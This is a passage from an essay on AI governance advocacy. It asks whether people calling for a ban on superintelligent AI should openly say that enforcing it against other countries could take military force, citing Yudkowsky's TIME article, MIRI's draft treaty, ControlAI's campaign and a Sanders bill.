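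The accusation is worth taking seriously because established companies often do favor rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. A new company may not be able to hire people to write risk assessments, for example. But Amodei's plan is mixed evidence for the accusation, since its waiting periods would most burden the company with the strongest model, which may well be Anthropic. A better test for capture is to ask who would write the rules, who could appeal against them, and whether a small company could comply.

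The plan Sacks attacked also contains no military measures, so his charge is not evidence of how military framing affects trust. If anything, it shows that advocates who leave out force still face suspicion about their motives.

When advocates propose using force, the suspicion that they are making a bid for control fits MIRI's draft treaty better than Yudkowsky's article. MIRI has no AI models to sell, but its draft would give a veto only to the United States and China. Scher and colleagues don't hide this, since the text is public. A government in Brazil or India might still suspect that the treaty uses humanity's safety to justify control by the two strongest countries, and might want a better guarantee than the authors' sincerity.

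### The case for candor

Yudkowsky defended his mention of airstrikes partly as a matter of honesty. The argument is that someone who supports a ban without knowing it could lead to war has not really agreed to the policy, so an advocate who knows of that risk and keeps quiet is collecting support under false pretenses.

Advocates have a much stronger reason to be open about the use of force when they propose international enforcement against outsiders than when they propose ordinary regulation. Nearly every law ultimately rests on force, but people who propose a building code don't mislead anyone by failing to mention that a builder who ignores enough fines may go to prison, because listeners already know how domestic law works. Most people don't expect a treaty to authorize the bombing of a country that never signed it, so an advocate who intends that and leaves it out is relying on the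 audience's false belief.

Advocates can also lose trust by staying silent about military force. One participant in the discussion of MAIM believed that many people in AI policy would privately accept a military response in some circumstances but never say so, because they had seen what happened to Yudkowsky. If that is true, a leaked message could damage them more than Yudkowsky's sentence about airstrikes did, because it would confirm the suspicion that moderates are hiding their real views. Critics may hold this silence against them even without a leak. Mike Solana, who runs the media company Pirate Wires, argued in 2023 that people who truly believed in extinction would already be acting far more drastically, so their restraint showed that they didn't believe it.

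Advocates can be candid, however, without putting their most frightening sentence in the most widely read place. A commenter on Yudkowsky's TIME article thought he should first have worked out a detailed proposal with policy experts, then pointed to it when he appealed to millions of lay readers. That would have been just as honest and much harder to caricature. MIRI wrote such a proposal two and a half years later. Readers of its draft can see the conditions on an attack and object to any of them.

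### Asking for a ban without mentioning force

Other advocates want the prohibition without leading with its enforcement. Andrea Miotti, who heads ControlAI, a group that lobbies legislators for a ban, published *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) in TIME three and a half years after Yudkowsky's article there. The headline and summary call for governments to act now instead of "waiting for another warning shot", and neither mentions airstrikes or any other means of enforcement. A hurried reader of this headline learns that someone wants a law, whereas VICE's 2023 headline presented someone as preferring nuclear war.

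In the same month, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development. Axios called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. Enforcing such a law within the United States requires inspectors, courts and fines, so Sanders conceals nothing about domestic enforcement by leaving out airstrikes.

Leaving out military force also makes coalitions easier to build. People who would never agree on when to bomb North Korea can sign the same one-sentence statement about superintelligence, as a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs and many civilians did in 2025. Their disagreement will come up once a government asks what to do about a country that refuses. Some signers would then accept force as a last resort, and others would rely on chip controls and sanctions and accept that the ban might fail. Both positions are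 honest, but an advocate who has already decided in favor of force and says only that governments will work out the details is open to the charge of deception that Yudkowsky was trying to avoid.
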